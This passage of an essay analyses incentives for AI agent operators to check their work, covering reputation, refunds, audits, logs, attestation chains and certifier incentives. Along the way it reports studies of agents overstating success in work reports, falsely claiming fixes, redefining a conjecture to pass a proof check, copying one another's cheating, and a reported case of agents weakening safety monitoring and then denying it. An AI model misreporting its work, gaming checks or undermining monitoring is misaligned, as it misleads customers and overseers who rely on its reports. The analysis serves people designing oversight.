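Large numbers can therefore make reputation work better for agents than for banks, which make fewer loans. The boom result, which treats all the lending as one big loan, still fits an operator whose agents share a weakness. This is a real risk for an operator that runs a thousand copies of one model, because they may all overlook the same fault. Vaid found that agents can also copy one another's cheating.

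Real jobs probably fall between the two cases, and customers may find it hard to tell which case theirs is closer to. If a flaw in a popular model breaks the systems of many operators at once, each can blame the model. If customers accept this excuse, operators have a reason to use the same model as everyone else. Delay in noticing faults causes trouble even when the faults are independent, because an agent can deliver all thousand systems before the first customer notices one.

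The temptation is greater still when an agent holds its customers' money. *Tempting the Agent* models an operator that can steal part of the funds and start again under a new name. Suppose it earns a 1 percent fee on the money it handles each month, values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, and could steal half of one month's money. Staying honest is then worth 20 percent of the monthly volume, and stealing is worth 50 percent, less the cost of starting again. If starting again costs $10,000, an operator that handles $10,000 a month stays honest. But an operator whose excellent record attracts $100,000 a month in customers' money gains $40,000 by stealing and only $20,000 by staying honest.

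The paper also finds that the penalty is weaker if part of the old record survives the misconduct. Averaging past ratings therefore produces a weak penalty. An agent with 200 perfect ratings that then receives a zero still scores 99.5 out of 100.

### Redoing the work or refunding the customer

An operator whose work has failed can try to keep its good name by making up for the loss, most simply by doing the work again. This is often cheap for an AI agent, which is good for the customer but gives the operator little reason to check the work beforehand. If the software company can repair a faulty ordering system for $50, a check saves it only 0.05 × $50 = $2.50 in repairs, so it would rather wait for complaints, even though the wholesaler loses orders in the meantime. As redoing work gets cheaper for agents, a promise to redo it becomes a weaker reason to get it right the first time.

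Refunds cost the operator more. Refunding the full $800 fee would make the check worth $40 to the operator. If the contract doesn't require a refund, customers can count on one only to the extent that the operator is likely to be able and willing to pay, as with a bank's implicit recourse.

How much a company will refund voluntarily depends on the value of its name. A company that can get a new name for free would abandon the old one rather than pay a refund. If a new name costs $180 in dues, the company might pay up to $180 to save the old one, which is just enough to make checking worthwhile. A rule that makes names costly to replace therefore encourages voluntary refunds as well as good work. The rule works less well when a shared defect breaks a thousand systems, because the company would owe $180,000 in refunds but could replace its name for $180.

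Friedman and Resnick give an example of voluntary compensation on the auction site eBay. After an accidental mix-up, a seller sent the buyer a check for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The seller evidently valued a clean record more than the extra money. The buyer was better off, but if he agreed, later buyers learned nothing about the mistake. When sellers can pay to keep complaints off their records, a clean record shows their willingness to pay rather than their care.

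The ERC-8004 registries handle this better. When a customer withdraws a rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but doesn't erase it. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, and the draft on Ethereum's website gives proof of a refund as an example. Later customers can then see both the fault and what the operator did about it. This shows that the designers expected refunds, but not how often operators pay them or whether those that do get more work afterwards. There is no record for AI operators like the one of rescues by credit card banks.

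### Harm that a refund can't undo

Redoing the work can't repair some failures. If the payment code leaks the wholesaler's customer list, a new version of the code won't make the list secret again. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's accounts, or gives medical advice that injures someone, money can compensate for part of the loss but can't restore what was lost. The operator may be able to stop further harm, for instance by cancelling stolen passwords. Some victims may also be people who never hired the agent and have no future business to withhold.

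A large enough payment could still give the operator a reason to prevent such harm, but the worst failures are usually rare and expensive. Suppose a leak would cost $60,000, and a check that costs $9 lowers its chance from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The check prevents $60 of expected losses, but a company whose reputation is worth $180 saves only 18 cents on average by making it. The reputation would have to be worth at least $9,000 for the company to recover the cost of the check.

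A good record is also weak evidence that a company guards against rare failures. A company that makes the check on every job has a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand jobs without a leak, and one that never makes it has a 14 percent chance. A thousand clean jobs are some evidence that the company makes the check, but not enough for a customer to trust it with data that must not leak.

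De Rossi and colleagues accept that trust should depend on what is at risk. They contrast ordering a pizza with a medical diagnosis, and offer customer ratings as one of several ways to establish trust, alongside independent checks of the work. For jobs with irreversible consequences, the operator needs to act before the harm occurs. It can make some mistakes repairable by keeping a backup that the agent can't delete, or by holding large payments for a day so that someone can cancel them.

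## Whether the customer can check that the agent checked

A loan buyer who can see whether the bank monitors can require monitoring by contract. The wholesaler could likewise require the agent's $9 check if it could see whether the agent had done it. It could agree to pay up to $30 extra for a checked system and nothing extra for an unchecked one. After the cost of the check, the software company would earn up to $21 more by checking, so it would have a reason to check even without a bond, a fee in escrow or a reputation to protect.

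Gorton and Pennacchi's test couldn't establish whether loan buyers could observe the bank in this way. AI work seems easier to observe. A banker's phone call to a borrower leaves little trace, and nobody can repeat last year's site visit, but a computer can record every file an agent opens and often run the same steps again. How much this helps depends on what the wholesaler wants to verify.

### The result, the check and the quality of the check

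The wholesaler might verify that the system works, that the agent ran a check, or that the check was good enough to find the likely faults. The table compares these for three kinds of work.

| Work | Is the result right? | Did the agent run a check? | Was the check a good one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The customer can run the proof checker itself | Hardly matters, since repeating the check is cheap | Yes, if the theorem is the one the customer meant |
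| Tested program | Known only for the cases the tests cover | A record of the test runs shows it | Depends on the tests, which are hard to judge |
| Open-ended research report | Often unclear for months | A record shows which sources the agent opened | An expert may have to redo much of the work |

A customer who receives a proof still has to read the theorem to check that it is the one they wanted. The DeepMind agents that redefined a conjecture's symbols produced proofs that passed the automatic check but proved something trivial. With a program, the difficulty is that the tests can miss bugs. Tests that place only one order at a time will never reveal that two quick clicks produce two charges.

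In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly argue that a customer can delegate proofs and formal code verification without trusting the agent, but that open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. They propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it until each piece fits an available test or proof. Splitting would help the customer check the ordering pages and the payment code separately, but both could pass their own tests and still charge some orders twice when combined, so someone would still have to test the whole system. A research report is harder to split, because verifying each fact in it doesn't show that the agent chose the facts that mattered.

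A contract that pays for any check gives the company a reason to run a token one. Suppose the company can spend $1 on a few trial orders that always succeed and leave the same record as the $9 check. It would run the $1 version and collect the extra $30, and the system would still have a 10 percent chance of a fault.

An agent can check work honestly and still do it poorly. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the planted faults. Some of these reviews may have been shallow, because a file counted as opened if the agent received a single distinctive line from it.

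A marketplace could also plant faults to measure the quality of a company's checks. The $9 check finds half of all faults, since it lowers the chance of a fault from 10 to 5 percent. If the marketplace slipped ten faults into subcontractors' code over many jobs, a company that made the full check would find about five and would have about one chance in 1,000 of finding none. A company that made the token check would probably find none. The planted faults would have to be fair tests. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each fault, and stopped reporting it once they had removed it.

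### The agent's own report

The easiest evidence of a check to get is the agent's own report, but Yang and colleagues found that agents' work reports are often wrong. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported when users challenged them, 69 percent overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database error by adding code to create the missing tables. The user restarted the server, got the same error and challenged the agent, which only then discovered that its new code threw away every instruction it should have carried out. A customer looking for signs of work would have found them, because the agent had edited the program.

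Other studies find the same problem but give weaker evidence of how common it is. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), agents misreporting their own actions made up 10.3 percent of the failures that users described, which leaves out any that users never noticed. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten claims by agents in a working multi-agent system that they had fixed a problem. Of the claims about code, 40 percent failed, or 50 percent counting only those that gave enough information to test. Ten claims are too few for a reliable rate, but the paper points out that other agents read such claims and build on them, so a single false one can damage a lot of later work.

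Even model developers can't rely on what their agents tell them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, and that one of them then falsely denied it. The company had no "satisfying explanation" yet. One case doesn't show how often agents make false denials, but a wholesaler is far less able than OpenAI to detect one.

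A customer with access to the record of an agent's work could catch many false reports automatically. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and compares each one with that record. On 419 reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The model behind the detector scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both methods depend on the record being accurate and complete.

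### Records and repeat runs

A record that the agent can't alter is better evidence than the agent's own report. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that logs which tools an agent used and what they returned, in files that the agent can read but not change. After each session, a separate program compares the logs with the agent's account and scores how well they match. This would expose an agent that claimed to have tested the payment code without running it. The customer would still have to rely on the agent's account of why it took each step.

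Such logs protect the software company from its agent, but not the wholesaler from the software company. The company saves the $9 and also runs the logging software, so it could edit the log or supply one from another job. The wholesaler would need a log kept by someone else, such as the firm whose servers the agent runs on. The company might object that the log reveals its methods or other customers' data. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data. They acknowledge that these add delay and require more computation. Such a proof would also establish only that the tests ran, not that they were adequate.

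Another option is to repeat the work. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different computers, so *TAO* (2025) accepts a repeat run that agrees with the original within a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) instead makes the computation exactly reproducible. If someone disputes a result, a committee reruns the computation and compares the outputs byte for byte, and the operator loses its deposit if at least two-thirds of the committee find a mismatch. Both approaches could catch an operator that secretly used a cheaper model, which is the temptation Sreenivas and Larson studied. Neither shows that the answer was good, because a careless check gives the same result when it is repeated.

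The advantage of AI work over bank work may also be shrinking. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's tests of models before release suggest several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. A contract that relies on observing the agent could therefore stop working when a newer model replaces the current one.

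### Watching an agent two steps away

Observation is harder when the delegating agent hires others. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain of delegation, which here runs from the wholesaler to its agent and, for part of the work, on to a subcontractor. The wholesaler often can't watch the subcontractor, because they have no contract that would give it the right. The agent may want to keep its supplier secret from its customer. The two links in the chain may also use different monitoring systems or have different privacy rules. The buyer of a loan participation was in much the same position with the borrower.

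Tomašev and colleagues propose passing accountability up the chain by attestation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that the other party can use without trusting its issuer. In their scheme, B monitors C, writes a short report on C's work, signs it cryptographically and sends it to A. A then checks B's own work and whether B properly verified C's. If C's work causes a loss, A claims against B under their contract, and B claims against C.

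*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that a signature can show who released an output and who authorised the delegation, but not whether the output was sound. Suppose B signs a statement that C's code scored 0.87 for quality. B can't later deny having said so, which would help the wholesaler in a dispute. But the score is still B's opinion, and B may not have looked at the code.

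Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of five attestations is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five are right about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to be right 95 percent of the time, each would have to be right about 99 percent of the time. If the five agents run on the same model, they may make mistakes on the same jobs. All five would then be right together more often, but when one was wrong, the others would be less likely to contradict it.

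Tomašev and colleagues propose breaking up long chains with "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human customer for new authority. The customer then has fewer statements to rely on, provided the agent accepting liability can afford to pay.

To rely on B's reports, A also has to trust B's ability to check C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring process. This takes less work than examining every job, but the certificate doesn't show that B followed the process on the wholesaler's job, or that the certificate still describes B after a change of model.

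### Auditing a few jobs at random

Someone can find out whether B followed its process by examining a few jobs chosen at random. Suppose that on a small job, skipping the check saves the operator $0.90, and that an audit always finds the omission and costs the operator its $9 fee. Auditing 10 percent of jobs is then enough, because 0.10 × $9 = $0.90. The ordering system is ten times as large, so the software company would have to lose $90. In general, if an audit finds an omission with probability d and the penalty is F, the share of jobs to audit is at least

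m/(dF).

If audits found only half of the omissions, the wholesaler would have to audit one job in five.

By the formula, the more often the wholesaler audits, the less the company needs to have at stake. If the wholesaler audited every job, the company would need a stake of only $9. With an audit of one job in ten it needs $90, and with one in twenty it needs $180. It also needs $180 at stake when it pays only for faults. But under that arrangement, a company that always checks still loses money through bad luck, whereas an accurate audit would cost it nothing.

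*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) applies this reasoning to a network in which anyone can offer a computer to run AI models. The network holds back each worker's earnings for a fixed period and confiscates them if an audit finds cheating. Long-standing workers have more to lose, so the network can audit them less. If the wholesaler's marketplace worked this way, a company that did one $800 job a day and waited 30 days for payment would always have $24,000 at stake. If audits were accurate, checking about one in 2,700 of its jobs would be enough, compared with one in 89 for a company on its first job. But the company would have to pay its subcontractors $9,000 before its first payment arrived, which many small operators couldn't afford.

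A larger penalty doesn't increase what an honest company loses on average to mistaken audits, because it allows proportionally fewer audits. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest company with probability f, and the audit rate is the lowest that deters neglect, the company loses an average of fm/d per job. For f of 2 percent and accurate detection, that is 18 cents on the ordering system, whether the penalty is $90 or $24,000. But a small company might not survive losing $24,000 by mistake.

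The wholesaler may also be tempted to cancel the audits. Once the company expects them, it always checks, so the audits never find anything and look like a waste of money. Having someone else commit to the audits in advance solves this. *TAO* charges users a fee to pay for random audits, and *EigenAI* proposes using its fees to pay small rewards for audits.

### Who checks the certifier

The certifier or auditor also has a reason to save effort. Suppose an audit takes $30 of work. The software company will usually have made its check if it expects audits, so a certifier that approves the job without looking will usually be right and save the $30. The company may eventually realise that the certifier isn't looking and stop checking too.

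*Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) shows that this can happen without an agreement between the two. Suppose a contractor must find objects in images and a verifier must repeat the work, and both get paid if their answers match. Each can save effort by always answering that the image is empty, and if each expects the other to do this, neither gains by looking. The paper proposes fining cheats, paying a bounty to whoever exposes them, and taking deposits so that the fines are certain to be paid. Tomašev and colleagues mention paying several agents for agreeing with the majority, which has the same weakness if every agent expects the others to report no fault.

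*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes a scheme that pays randomly chosen checkers a small sum even when they find nothing. If a checker reports a mistake, the loser of the dispute pays the winner a large penalty, which discourages false alarms. But a checker earns the small sum for taking part, whether or not it checks the work. The chance of winning the penalty is a reason to check only if mistakes are common enough, so the incentive weakens as the people doing the work become more honest.

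A marketplace could keep the certifier alert by sending it some jobs where the marketplace knows the agent skipped the check. If one audit in twenty is a planted job and the certifier can't tell which, approving everything saves it $30 an audit but carries a 5 percent chance of being caught each time. A penalty of $600 is enough to make doing the audit worthwhile. With audits on 10 percent of jobs, the marketplace would need only one planted job for every 200 real ones. It would also have to choose the certifiers itself, because a software company that could choose its own would prefer a lenient one.

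Earlier work on outsourced database queries also suggests that supervision needn't cost much. In *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012), the data's owner occasionally checks the answers of two servers, which face a fine if the check shows that their answers are wrong. An owner who checks a small fraction α of queries pays only 1 + α times the price of a single computation. But a query has one right answer, so the owner can recognise a wrong one. A research report is more expensive to audit because two competent experts may disagree about whether the agent was careful.

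Competition could undermine even cheap supervision. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may skip expensive checks to undercut their rivals on price or speed. They propose making some checks compulsory, for example on financial transactions and health data. Such a rule might well cover the wholesaler's payment code. But if it required only a record that a check took place, the $1 version would be the cheapest way to comply.
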